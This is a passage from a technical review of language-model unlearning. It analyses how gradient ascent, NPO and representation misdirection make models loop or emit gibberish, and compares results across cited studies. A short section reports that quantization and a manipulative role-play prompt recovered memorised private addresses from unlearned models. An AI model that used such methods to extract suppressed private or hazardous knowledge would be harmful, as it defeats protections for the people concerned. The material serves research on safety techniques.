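The harm was greatest in the layers nearest the input, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge. The effect in the output layer was also large and, unlike the effects in the other layers, did not settle near zero. They suggest that training keeps rescaling this layer's outputs to push an unbounded objective further, which is consistent with logits drifting apart after the target's probability has been removed.

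Their remedy is to multiply each token's term in the loss by $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. With α = 1, a target token with probability 0.004 gets a gradient of about 0.004 on its logit instead of 0.996. They describe this as a kind of early stopping.

The training used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients, and also capped the size of the overall gradient. The derivation leaves out both, so it predicts the direction of the damage more reliably than its speed.

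A high loss on the forget set can also coexist with very little useful forgetting. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches the loss on those answers had passed 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies. Its replies to the examples printed in the paper became nothing but whitespace only after about 1,000 batches. The harmful replies probably persisted because the loss depends only on the probability of the exact wording in the forget set, so probability taken from one harmful answer can go to another. Yao and colleagues concluded that training should continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply, but by the argument above, gradient ascent does the least forgetting and the most squeezing in those later batches.

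### Why the same token wins everywhere

A loop requires the same token to become the most likely one in many contexts, so squeezing in a single context does not by itself explain it. If the second most likely token replaced the first separately at every position, the output would be a series of different second choices.

The model's contexts share parameters, so an update made for one changes the logits in others, and a token that gains in one context may be the target in the next. The extreme case is a model that cannot tell its contexts apart at all. Let $f_j$ be the share of forget-set positions at which token *j* is the target. Averaged over those positions, one ascent step changes its logit by

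$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,(p_j - f_j)$$

Gradient ascent raises a token's logit if the model predicts the token more often than it occurs as a target. Suppose tokens A and B are each the target half the time and C never is. The model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Only C's logit rises, even though C is the least likely of the three. After ten steps with η = 1, C has a probability of 0.91.

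So the token that ends up most likely need not have been the second choice at any position. It may only need to be slightly plausible in many places and rarely a target, which could explain loops of unremarkable words like "always". One could test this by comparing the forget set's token counts with the model's average predictions over it. If the two matched exactly, the model would not change at all, but this balance is unstable because any small excess in a token's predicted probability grows.

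Real models fall between this extreme and fully separate contexts. According to Ren, the effect of a push in one context on another depends on how strong the squeezing was, how similarly the model treats the two contexts, and how confident the model already is in the other context.

Upward pushes on good text can undo the squeezing if they apply to the same context as the downward pushes, with equal strength. The $p_j$ terms then cancel, and only the logits of the two tokens concerned change. Ren tested differing contexts in a toy model that has a vocabulary of 16 and predicts each token from the one before it. Half the training pushed random sequences up, and half pushed other random sequences down equally hard. The distributions became clearly more peaked, though the most likely token sometimes changed during training. Upward pushes alone made the distributions flatter.

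The experiment is small, and Ren's tests on full language models concern preference training, not unlearning. But the experiment has the same structure as gradient difference, which lowers probabilities in one set of contexts and raises them in another.

### What the retain term protects

Gradient difference minimizes

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

where the two losses are average prediction losses on the two sets and λ is the weight on the retain set. At a position in retained text, the added term raises the logit of the correct next token by ηλ(1 − *p*), with *p* its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. This is squeezing in reverse: the strongest wrong token suffers most.

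The retain term protects the text in the retain set and whatever the model treats as similar, but not what the model writes after a forgotten question. In principle, a flexible enough model could satisfy both the forget and retain terms by looping endlessly after forgotten questions and writing perfect prose on the retain set.

Shared parameters make this hard, and the two pushes are badly matched. A retained token with probability 0.95 gets an upward push of only 0.05λ, while a target token whose probability is nearly zero still gets a downward push of almost 1. The retain term gets stronger only after the probability of the retained text has begun to fall. The combined objective also has no lower bound, and raising the forget loss by 10 improves it whenever the retain loss rises by less than 10/λ.

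A simplified case shows where the two might balance. Let a retained context have two possible tokens, one correct and one wrong. Spillover from each ascent step lowers the correct token's logit by η*s* and raises the wrong one's by the same amount, while the retain term pushes both the other way by ηλ(1 − *p*). The pushes cancel when

$$p = 1 - \frac{s}{\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the correct token's probability balances at 0.9 for a spillover of 0.1 and at 0.5 for a spillover of 0.5. If the spillover is 1 or more, there is no balance, and the probability falls towards zero.

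Even when each correct token has a probability of 0.9, plain sampling has only a 12% chance of choosing twenty in a row without an error. If ascent has raised the probability of the same wrong token in many contexts, one error can put that token into the text, and the copying described earlier makes it more likely to appear again. This is probably why loops also appear in answers to retained questions, including the answer about the Eiffel Tower that ends in "work work work".

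The model is most likely to break down on retained questions that look like forgotten ones. Yao and colleagues found that the format of the retain set matters a great deal. If the forget set consists of questions and answers and the retain set doesn't, the model can learn to break down in response to the format alone. They recommend using the same format for both.

They also found ordinary training on the retain set inadequate. What worked best for them was a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's next-token distribution and the new one:

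$$\sum_v p_{\text{orig}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{orig}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)}$$

Wang and colleagues compared two retain terms, ordinary training on the retain set and a KL term, with NPO as the unlearning objective. Both protected other data, but the KL term did so more strongly. This may be because the KL term preserves the probabilities of all the reasonable next tokens, while ordinary training supports only the one that comes next in the retain set.

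Gradient ascent still failed in their main comparison, even with the KL term. The scores below are for Llama 2 on TOFU's model utility measure. This measure combines the probability the model gives to the right answers, how closely its own answers match them, and how probable they are relative to wrong answers, all on material the model should keep.

| Authors removed | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent with KL term | Weighted gradient ascent with KL term |
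|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.62 |

The two-author model may have survived mainly because its training was short. Two authors have forty question-and-answer pairs, so five passes in batches of sixteen take at most fifteen steps, and in the run without a retain term the worst harm began after step 20. The weighted version kept nearly all its utility with the same retain term and the same number of passes. This is good evidence that the damage came from a push that doesn't fade, though Wang and colleagues tuned the weighting exponent for each setting. We can't tell from a utility of zero whether the model was producing loops or random words.

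### "Harry" and "ikea"

Yao and colleagues published some of the earliest samples of broken text from an unlearned language model. They trained three models on the first Harry Potter novel and then tried to remove it. Their "GA" models combine gradient ascent with the KL term on other fiction, so they are closer to gradient difference than to gradient ascent alone. They prompted the models with 200-character passages from the novel and used greedy decoding.

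OPT-1.3B continued the printed passages with "Harry Harry Harry" until the sample ended, whether or not the passage was in the forget set. The two larger models produced only whitespace. For all three, the share of distinct tokens in an output was 0.007, about the same as for one token repeated 140 times. The same models still wrote readable sentences on ordinary fiction.

It is odd that "Harry" gained probability, since it must be one of the most frequent targets in the book. This may be because it is also a plausible next word at thousands of positions where the book has a different word. By the formula for indistinguishable contexts, its probability would rise if the model predicted it even slightly more often than it occurred, but nobody seems to have checked whether the model did.

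The "ikea" sample comes from a fine-tuning baseline, though it resembles the gradient ascent samples. The baseline is OPT-1.3B trained further on other books, with no attempt to make it unlearn Harry Potter. Given a passage about a giant chessboard, the model wrote "ikea" eight times with a stray full stop, then "was ikea", and then returned to the chessmen. Small models fall into temporary loops like this under greedy decoding even without unlearning.

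Another sample is also weaker evidence when compared with the original model's output. After about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent, a model answered a harmless question about European languages by repeating "### Answer:", so looping appears to have spread beyond the forget set. But the original OPT-2.7B answered one prompt with a long run of "###" before any unlearning. The marker was part of the prompt template for at least some of the models, and they were prone to repeat it even without unlearning.

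The diversity scores also need checking against the text. After unlearning harmful answers, Llama 2 replied to many harmful prompts with an obvious loop, "texttt" repeated without spaces. Yet its share of distinct tokens was 0.95, compared with 0.36 for the original model. The measure probably counted each unbroken string as a single word.

Yao and colleagues did not regard such output as a failure. They argued that harmless nonsense is the best one can expect when a model has only bad examples to learn from. They also tried shifting the removed probability to readable text by training the model to answer forgotten prompts with random harmless replies. On harmful prompts, OPT-1.3B's share of distinct tokens rose from 0.12 to 0.83, but the learning rate in that run was ten times lower, which may explain part of the increase. On Harry Potter, the share stayed at 0.007.

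One of their runs fits the theory badly. They used gradient ascent with the KL term to make OPT-1.3B forget a set of false answers. On forgotten questions it produced mostly whitespace. Asked what happens if you tie balloons to your house, a question of the kind it was supposed to keep answering, it began:

> Question the your they the you I you have what I don don

The original model had answered in sentences. Replies to most of the other retained questions in the sample were no better, with nearly all common words in no grammatical order. This is closer to random-token gibberish than to a loop, though it came from the same model that repeated whitespace elsewhere. The retained contexts received only spillover, which the KL term counteracted, so perhaps they stayed in the early stage of the worked example, where probability has left the right token but has not concentrated on any other.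 OPT-2.7B wrote ordinary sentences on retained questions after the same kind of unlearning, so the jumble may be specific to one badly tuned run.

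## Negative preference optimization, and its outputs beside those of gradient ascent

Gradient ascent keeps pushing the model away from an answer at full strength after the model has forgotten it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens this push as the model forgets. This limits the damage, but the remaining damage is often of the same kind, and a badly tuned NPO model can repeat the same word as a gradient ascent model.

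### The loss and its weight

Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A forget set supplies only answers to reject, so they dropped the preferred answer from the formula. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss for that answer is

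$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β is a positive constant. Training lowers the loss by lowering *r*. The loss can't fall below zero, whereas the objective of gradient ascent has no lower bound. The NPO gradient is the gradient ascent gradient times a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\;\nabla_\theta \log p(\text{answer})$$

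At the start, *r* and the weight are both 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight is still about 0.77 when the answer has a hundredth of its original probability, but it falls to about 0.013 when *r* reaches $e^{-50}$. Because *r* covers the whole answer, a 50-token answer reaches that value when each token still keeps 37% of its original probability.

A larger β makes the weight shrink sooner as *r* falls. With β = 1, the weight at *r* = 0.01 is 0.02. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every *r*, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

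The weight changes the size of an answer's gradient but not its direction, so squeezing still favours the most likely alternative. How far the squeezing goes depends heavily on the length of the answer. The table below gives the NPO weight at each stage of the earlier worked example, in which the target starts at 0.60 and the runner-up at 0.25, with β = 0.1. The last column is for a 20-token answer in which every token follows the same course.

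| Target | Runner-up | Weight, one-token answer | Weight, 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| 0.004 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |

NPO is barely gentler than gradient ascent on a one-token answer. With a 20-token answer, NPO has almost stopped pushing the target token's probability down by the time it reaches 0.10, when another token is the most likely but does not yet have all the probability. By this reasoning, NPO should do more damage when the forget set consists of short answers. Comparing forget sets that differ only in answer length could test this.

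Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which they note is insensitive to the scale of the loss. If the NPO gradients for all forget-set answers shrink at the same rate and the loss has no other term, AdamW may partly restore the size of the updates. A retain term prevents this because the retain gradient makes up a growing share of each update as the NPO gradient shrinks. This is probably one reason NPO works best with a retain term.

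### Slower divergence

Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves a model away from its starting point much more slowly than gradient ascent does. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The theorem covers logistic regression, a single-layer model with two possible outputs, and assumes that the forget-set inputs are nearly unrelated to one another. A language model meets neither condition, so the theorem explains why NPO tends to move it more slowly but doesn't predict how fast it will move.

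To illustrate the gap, suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of an answer by 1, and each step of NPO lowers it by the NPO weight, with β = 0.1.

| Fall in log-probability | Steps of gradient ascent | Steps of NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | about 760 |
| 100 | 100 | about 110,000 |

Early in training, NPO and gradient ascent behave almost the same. NPO also keeps lowering the probability of the text to be forgotten for as long as training continues, so a high learning rate or a long run can still make the model's output break down as it does under gradient ascent.

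The TOFU experiments in the same paper fit this account. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 for ten passes over the forget set and compared it with a model retrained without the removed authors. They measured forgetting by the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the two models, so a high value means that the test found no significant difference. With two authors removed, gradient ascent's score peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, with or without a retain term. NPO's score reached a plateau and stayed there. With 20 authors removed, only NPO with a retain term kept the p-value above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility.

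Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting score and the utility, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They suggest that the retain term preserves sentence templates while NPO removes the facts. The retrained model also answers in fluent sentences with wrong facts, so keeping the templates makes the unlearned model more like it.

### Sample answers on TOFU

The paper prints one pair of answers to the same question, from two models trained to forget ten authors. The question asks for the name of a geology author born in Karachi in 1975, and the correct answer is Hina Ameen. The model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term answered "narr narr narr narr narr". The model unlearned with NPO and the same retain term answered in a complete sentence but gave the wrong name, Adeel Ahmed Riaz. Zhang and colleagues describe the outputs of gradient ascent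 as gibberish, but this sample is a repetition loop.

Li and colleagues used greedy decoding and found a similar contrast in Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, after removing 20 authors. Gradient ascent produced the long run of "always" quoted earlier. Asked about an author's language, the NPO model produced "She mainly writes in English". The original model's answer was also English, so the NPO model paraphrased the answer it was supposed to forget. The two samples answer different questions, which makes them a weaker comparison than the "narr" pair.

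The loop did better than the paraphrase on automatic scores. It scored 0.00 on all three measures of how much of the target answer survives, while the paraphrase scored 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34. Li and colleagues call the paraphrase a case of spurious unlearning, because its scores are low even though it still reveals the information.

They traced both methods through training to explain the difference. They first drew varied answers from the original model and sorted them by probability into a top fifth, a middle two fifths and a bottom two fifths. Another language model judged the top group closest in meaning to the target answers. They then tracked each group's probability while unlearning pushed the targets down. The already likely answers gained probability at first under both methods. They kept those gains under NPO, but under gradient ascent their probability later collapsed along with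 everything else's.

These curves match the early rows of the worked example, where probability moves from the target to the runner-up. The late collapse under gradient ascent needs a further explanation, which may be the spread described earlier of one token, such as "always", across contexts. But the curves track only answers that the original model was likely to give, so they show that probability left those answers but not whether it went to one token or to thousands. The "always" sample doesn't show this either, because it came from greedy decoding.

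Li and colleagues also tried to prevent squeezing by lowering the probability of the alternatives along with that of the target. One version applies part of this reduction to the most likely tokens at each position. The other samples whole high-probability answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. With both versions, the probability of the target and of its likely paraphrases fell steadily, and an AI judge rated the outputs as more natural than those of the older methods.

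The version with whole answers tests the squeezing account better than the token version does. In the token version, if the most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability and receive a share λ of the push in proportion to their probabilities, the update is ordinary gradient ascent multiplied by 1 − λ. For a confident model, the token version therefore mostly shrinks the step, and a smaller step would reduce the damage whether or not squeezing caused it.

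NPO's advantage over gradient difference was also uneven. Li and colleagues report a score that combines utility and fluency, and the original models score 0.71 to 0.76 on it.

| Authors removed | Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gradient difference | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2 | NPO with retain term | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
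| 10 | NPO with retain term | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 20 | Gradient difference | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 20 | NPO with retain term | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

NPO has clearly higher utility than gradient difference only for the two larger models with 20 authors removed. In both cases where its utility is lower by 0.05 or more, NPO had also forgotten more, so more thorough unlearning may explain part of the gap.

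### Both objectives in one experiment

The ReLearn study contains the largest set of side-by-side results. Its forget sets were 20 TOFU authors and the privacy part of KnowUnDo, a benchmark of GPT-4-written questions about sensitive personal details. Xu and colleagues tested the TOFU models on the training questions and the KnowUnDo models on separate validation questions. They used Llama 2 on both sets and Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google, on KnowUnDo only. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, and left the original weights fixed.

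Each baseline combined gradient ascent or NPO with a retain term, which was either ordinary training on the retain set or a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues ran each combination with and without SURE, a technique that updates only the modules with the largest forget-set gradients. Their own method, ReLearn, uses ordinary training on vague, harmless answers that another language model wrote to variations of the forget-set questions. It has no loss term that lowers the probability of the original answers.

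The table gives mean perplexity on forget-set questions for the versions without SURE, followed in brackets by GPT-4o's fluency rating out of 5.

| Method | Llama 2, TOFU | Llama 2, KnowUnDo | Gemma 2, KnowUnDo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.00 (4.88) | 8.60 (4.90) | 9.97 (4.95) |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 2.84 (1.03) | 1.33 (1.01) | above $10^6$ (1.15) |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 2.85 (1.03) | 43.71 (1.20) | 12.34 (1.04) |
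| NPO, retain training | $10^7$ or more (1.25) | 1.46 (1.12) | above $10^{12}$ (1.85) |
| NPO, KL penalty | $10^9$ or more (3.76) | 27.08 (4.65) | above $10^{13}$ (2.03) |
| ReLearn | 29.42 (4.76) | 13.23 (4.94) | 25.33 (4.87) |

Only the TOFU column suggests that gradient ascent makes a model loop, which gives low perplexity, and that NPO makes it produce random words, which gives high perplexity. On KnowUnDo, both objectives scored close to the minimum of 1 when combined with retain training. On Gemma 2, the scores for gradient ascent cover the whole range. Its two variants with SURE scored 1.53 and above $10^9$, and all four variants used the same learning rate.

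The samples contradict the reading even on TOFU. When asked about a forgotten author's contribution to fiction, the gradient ascent model alternated a dollar sign with a question mark, and the NPO model produced only line breaks, which had a perplexity of 1.90. On KnowUnDo, Xu and colleagues asked both models how fans could reach a certain author, and each model repeated "at" 128 times.

On retained questions, NPO causes the same kind of damage as gradient ascent, but less of it. Asked about an author's other award nominations, the gradient ascent model gave the half-broken "Besides the at at the Venice Lux" answer quoted earlier. The NPO model wrote a sentence that reads well except for the phrase "nominated for at at the Venezia Beach Literary Festival". Its facts were wrong, but the stray "at" damaged it far less. The pattern is the same on TOFU. The gradient ascent model began to describe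 an author's father as a pastor and then fell into dollar signs and question marks, while the NPO model put two line breaks before an otherwise complete sentence. In all four answers, the intruding token is the one that the same model repeats on forgotten questions.

All these samples come from versions with retain training and SURE. On KnowUnDo, NPO and gradient ascent used the same learning rate and ended up repeating the same word. On TOFU, NPO used three times the learning rate of gradient ascent, and the two ended up repeating different words. This is consistent with NPO following the same path as gradient ascent more slowly, though two cases are very little evidence.

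The loops also hid information that the models still held. Xu and colleagues rounded the parameters to a coarser number format and asked again for an address. The gradient ascent model, which had answered with a loop before the rounding, now gave the memorised street and city after a single stray "at". The NPO model, which had produced a jumble of numbers and place names, now gave them without any stray words. Over the whole test, rounding cut the measured rate of forgetting by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO. A manipulative role-play prompt cut it by 5.0% and 9.1%. Both results suggest that NPO had suppressed the answers less deeply than gradient ascent had.

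### What the perplexities measure

The enormous averages for NPO are hard to take at face value. If a model draws a token from its own distribution, the expected value of one divided by that token's probability is at most the size of the vocabulary, because each token contributes exactly 1 to the sum:

$$\sum_v p(v)\cdot\frac{1}{p(v)} = 32{,}000$$

Perplexity is the geometric mean of these inverse probabilities, so it should average no more than 32,000 when a model scores text sampled from it under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from at most five tokens at each step, which lowers the limit further. An average of $10^9$ means the text was scored under a different distribution from the one that produced it.

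Neither the paper nor the README of its code repository, zjunlp's *Knowledge Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2023), names the scoring model. Gradient ascent and NPO produced identical runs of "at" in answer to the same question, but the runs scored 1.22 and 1.25 respectively. The original model and the ReLearn model gave another answer in the same words, but it scored 16.62 and 17.72. Each model probably scored its own output, because a single fixed scorer would have given the same text the same score.

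Each model also seems to have scored the answer without the question. The original model reproduced the TOFU answers to be forgotten almost word for word, with 98% of their words in the right order. Given the question, its perplexity on its own answers should be close to 1, but the reported average is 17, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.06. A missing question would explain this. It could also explain some of the enormous values, since even a readable answer may be very improbable for a damaged model without the question.

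The figures also support the earlier guess that a few extreme outputs dominate the averages, so a median would have been far more informative than a mean. NPO with a KL penalty averaged at least $10^9$ on forgotten TOFU questions despite a fluency rating of 3.76. The NPO variant whose TOFU samples were printed averaged at least $10^7$ on forgotten questions and $10^8$ on retained ones, but its two samples scored only 1.90 and 5.14.

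### Matching the learning rates

Xu and colleagues chose each baseline's learning rate separately, from four values between 0.000005 and 0.0003, to get the best balance of forgetting, retention and language quality. This compares the methods fairly at their best, but it doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the strength of training. On Gemma 2, every NPO variant used a rate 30 times that of every gradient ascent variant. On KnowUnDo with Llama 2, gradient ascent with a KL penalty used 60 times the rate of NPO with the same penalty, so the gap in fluency between them, 1.20 against 4.65, is not evidence about the objectives.

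Only four of the twelve possible pairs share a learning rate, a dataset and a retain term. All four used Llama 2. Each cell below gives the value for gradient ascent first, then the value for NPO.

| Setting | Learning rate | Perplexity, forgotten questions | Fluency, forgotten questions | Fluency, retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, KL penalty | 0.0001 | 2.85; $10^9$ or more | 1.03; 3.76 | 1.01; 3.60 |
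| TOFU, KL penalty, SURE | 0.0001 | 2.87; $10^9$ or more | 1.03; 3.72 | 1.01; 3.67 |
| KnowUnDo, KL penalty, SURE | 0.00001 | 1.27; 1.30 | 1.01; 1.01 | 1.00; 1.25 |
| KnowUnDo, retain training, SURE | 0.000005 | 1.86; 9.61 | 1.01; 1.11 | 1.44; 2.98 |

At equal learning rates, NPO was more fluent than gradient ascent on retained questions in every comparison. On forgotten questions, it was far more fluent on TOFU and about as bad on KnowUnDo. The four pairs are consistent with a simple explanation: NPO does the same kind of damage as gradient ascent but less of it, and how much less depends on the setting. None of the pairs suggests that NPO turns loops into random words.

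A modest change in training moved NPO from fluent text to loops. On KnowUnDo with a KL penalty, NPO without SURE scored 4.65 for fluency on forgotten questions. Adding SURE and doubling the learning rate lowered the score to 1.01, with a perplexity of 1.30. Because both changed together, their effects can't be separated.

### Concentration or flattening

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to a two-stage "probability seesaw". In the first stage, lowering the probability of the most likely token raises that of the next most likely ones, which may reveal the same sensitive information. In the second, continued training lowers those too and spreads the probability over random tokens. They argue that the distribution becomes more uniform straight away if the original model has one dominant choice. They conclude that both gradient ascent and NPO drive the model towards randomness, whereas Ren's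 analysis of squeezing predicts that nearly all the probability ends up on one token.

The evidence is a set of charts showing the five most likely tokens before and after unlearning. In the Llama 2 chart for NPO, the original model's second most likely token has become the most likely, as expected from squeezing. In the chart for gradient ascent, the most likely tokens after unlearning are unrelated to the question. In the Gemma 2 charts, the original model's distribution has a single peak, and the distribution after unlearning is flatter.

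The top five of 32,000 tokens give a limited picture of the distribution, because its entropy also depends on how much probability lies outside them. "Random" may mean that these five tokens are irrelevant, about equally likely, or both. Only equal likelihood contradicts squeezing.

Sampling was limited to these five tokens. If all five had stayed equally likely throughout, the chance of drawing the same one 128 times would be about one in $10^{89}$, so "at" must have been much more likely than the other four for most of the loop. Its overall probability could still have been low. In the earlier example, "at" had a probability of 0.03 and every other token about a thousandth of that, which is close to a uniform distribution. Under the decoding settings in the ReLearn study, such a model would still fill at least 97% of its outputs entirely with "at". The charts and the loops could therefore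 both be accurate, because the sampler can turn a fairly flat distribution after the question into a loop. Repetition would then sharpen the distribution further.

Squeezing can itself produce a long flat stage. The rise in a token's logit is proportional to its probability, so alternatives that all start out very unlikely rise slowly and stay close together. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.90, one alternative has 0.006, and 29 others have about 0.003 each. Gradient ascent with η = 1 then gives:

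| Steps | Target | Leading alternative | Each of the 29 others | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.014 | 3.1 |
| 18 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.032 | 4.9 |
| 30 | near 0 | 0.18 | 0.028 | 4.7 |
| 40 | near 0 | 0.93 | 0.003 | 0.7 |

By step 18 the target has almost disappeared, and the distribution is nearly as flat as it can be over 31 tokens. The leading alternative takes another 22 steps to become dominant. In the earlier example, with a runner-up at 0.25, this took only five steps in total. A confident model with many weak alternatives should therefore have a flat distribution soon after the target disappears and a concentrated one if training continues. This matches what Xu and colleagues report for Gemma 2, except that their second stage is missing. That stage would require an effect that carries over between contexts, because within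 one context only the target's logit falls.

NPO is likely to stop in the flat stage. For a 20-token answer with β = 0.1, its gradient weight is already below 0.1 when the target token's probability in this example has fallen to 0.19 and the entropy is about 4.7 bits. This is the best theoretical reason to expect random words from NPO and loops from gradient ascent.

But a flat distribution gives unreadable text only if its tokens don't fit the context. If the 30 alternatives are plausible first names, sampling from them produces a fluent wrong answer such as "Adeel Ahmed Riaz", but if they are unrelated fragments, it produces gibberish. The outcome probably depends on which less probable tokens the original model favored at each position and how well the retain term protects them. Recording the full entropy at the first answer position at regular steps during training would show which stage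 each model had reached.

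## Representation misdirection: why scrambled activations can give random words

Gradient ascent and NPO push down the probabilities of particular tokens. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead changes the activations in one middle layer, and the later layers, whose weights stay the same, turn those activations into probabilities. RMU's loss has no term for any token, so the squeezing effect, in which a runner-up gains the probability that a target token loses, doesn't apply directly. The model's output depends on how the later layers respond to activations unlike those they received in training.

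### The loss, term by term

Take one layer of the model. Let $h_j$ be its activation at position *j* of a text, and $h_j^0$ the original model's activation at the same place. RMU minimizes

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h_j - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h_j - h_j^0\rVert^2$$

The vector *u* is a random unit vector, *c* sets the length of the target, and α weights the retain term. The forget term pulls every activation on forget-set text towards the point *cu*, while the retain term holds activations on retain-set text where they were. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis of one unlearned chat model, notes that RMU draws *u* once, before training, and keeps it throughout.

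RMU draws each component of *u* at random between 0 and 1 and then rescales the vector, so all the components are positive and the direction is only partly random. Two independent draws have a cosine of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Models trained with different random vectors therefore have rather similar targets.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), Dang, Pham and colleagues applied RMU with typical settings to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 32 layers. They steered layer 7 with *c* = 6.5 and α = 1,200, and updated only layers 5 to 7 for 500 steps. The forget set held biology papers and code-repository passages about hacking, and the retain set held Wikipedia text. They tested forgetting on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).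 Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

The target's length matters as much as its direction. With *c* = 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, activations on forget text started out shorter than *c* and grew towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than *c* and hardly changed. Dang and colleagues therefore proposed Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length. With a multiple of 5 at layer 7, accuracy on the biology questions fell further, to 23.7%, and MMLU accuracy fell to 55.0%.

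The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), an earlier relative of RMU that uses a different target. CUT gives the model two prompts, "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and "You are an expert at" the same subject. It subtracts the expert activation from the novice one, multiplies the difference by 50 and adds the result to the original activation on forget text. The sum is the target, so it varies with the original activation, whereas RMU uses the same target for every activation.

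### From a forget prompt to the next token

Suppose RMU has succeeded completely, so that a question about viruses has the activation *cu* at every position of layer 7. In the next layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. Because all those positions hold the same vector, the average is the same whatever the weights. The positions stay identical through every remaining layer, and the final component computes the same logits at each. The logits would also be the same for any other forget prompt, whatever words the model had already added to its answer.

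Complete steering would thus produce the fixed next-token distribution discussed earlier. Greedy decoding would then produce a loop, unless the top token was the end marker, in which case the answer would be empty. Sampling would produce unrelated words if the distribution was flat.

The loss does not determine whether the distribution is flat or peaked. The later layers compute it from *cu*, an input they were not trained on. A plausible guess is that layers with no usable context fall back on something like overall token frequencies. Sampling would then give mostly commas, "the", "of" and other common tokens in no particular order. A string of rare words such as "lantern" and "vinegar" would need a much flatter distribution.

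### Why steering is rarely complete

Shkabrii and colleagues split RMU's forget term into two parts. For *m* positions with average activation $\bar h$,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \lVert h_j - cu\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar h - cu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right-hand side moves the average activation to the target, and the second term shrinks the differences between positions. Only shrinking these differences removes context. For example, two positions with activations (6.5, 2) and (6.5, −2) average exactly to a target of (6.5, 0), but later layers can still easily tell them apart.

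This matters because Dang and colleagues define the activation in their loss as the average over all the tokens of a text. Taken literally, that loss contains only the part that moves the average, and it would be zero in the example above. But their theory assumes that every token reaches the target. Training on averages may also push individual tokens there, since the same weights process all of them, but the loss doesn't require it.

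A second obstacle is that the model reads from left to right. The activation at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the opening words of a prompt have the same activations whether the prompt goes on to discuss viruses or violins. If such an opening is equally common in the forget and retain sets, both terms act on the same activation, and the best compromise is

$$h = \frac{c\,u + \alpha\,h^0}{1+\alpha}$$

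With α = 1,200, the activation moves less than a thousandth of the way to the target. Steering can begin only once the text is recognizably hazardous. Later layers can still attend to the unsteered opening, and how much they do so can vary by position. The words the model generates may also look less like forget text as the answer grows, especially if they are nonsense, which could weaken the steering.

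An experiment by Dang and colleagues fits this account. They replaced the Wikipedia retain set with general biology papers and ordinary code, which share far more wording with the forget set. Adaptive RMU then had almost no effect at most layers, and accuracy on the biology questions stayed near 63%. At layers 6 and 10, accuracy on those questions fell below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%. When the retain and forget sets are similar, the method seems either to remove very little knowledge or to damage the model broadly.

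### How random the logits are

Dang and colleagues explain nonsense from RMU models by the randomness of their logits. They assume that steering puts every token of a forget text at *cu* plus a small error ε, and they treat ε as normally distributed noise. Let *g* stand for the later layers, *J* for the derivative of *g* at *cu*, and *W* for the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. For a small error,

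$$\text{logits} \approx W g(cu) + W J \varepsilon$$

The logits then follow a normal distribution centered on $W g(cu)$. Dang and colleagues interpret this randomness as low confidence, which they think leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

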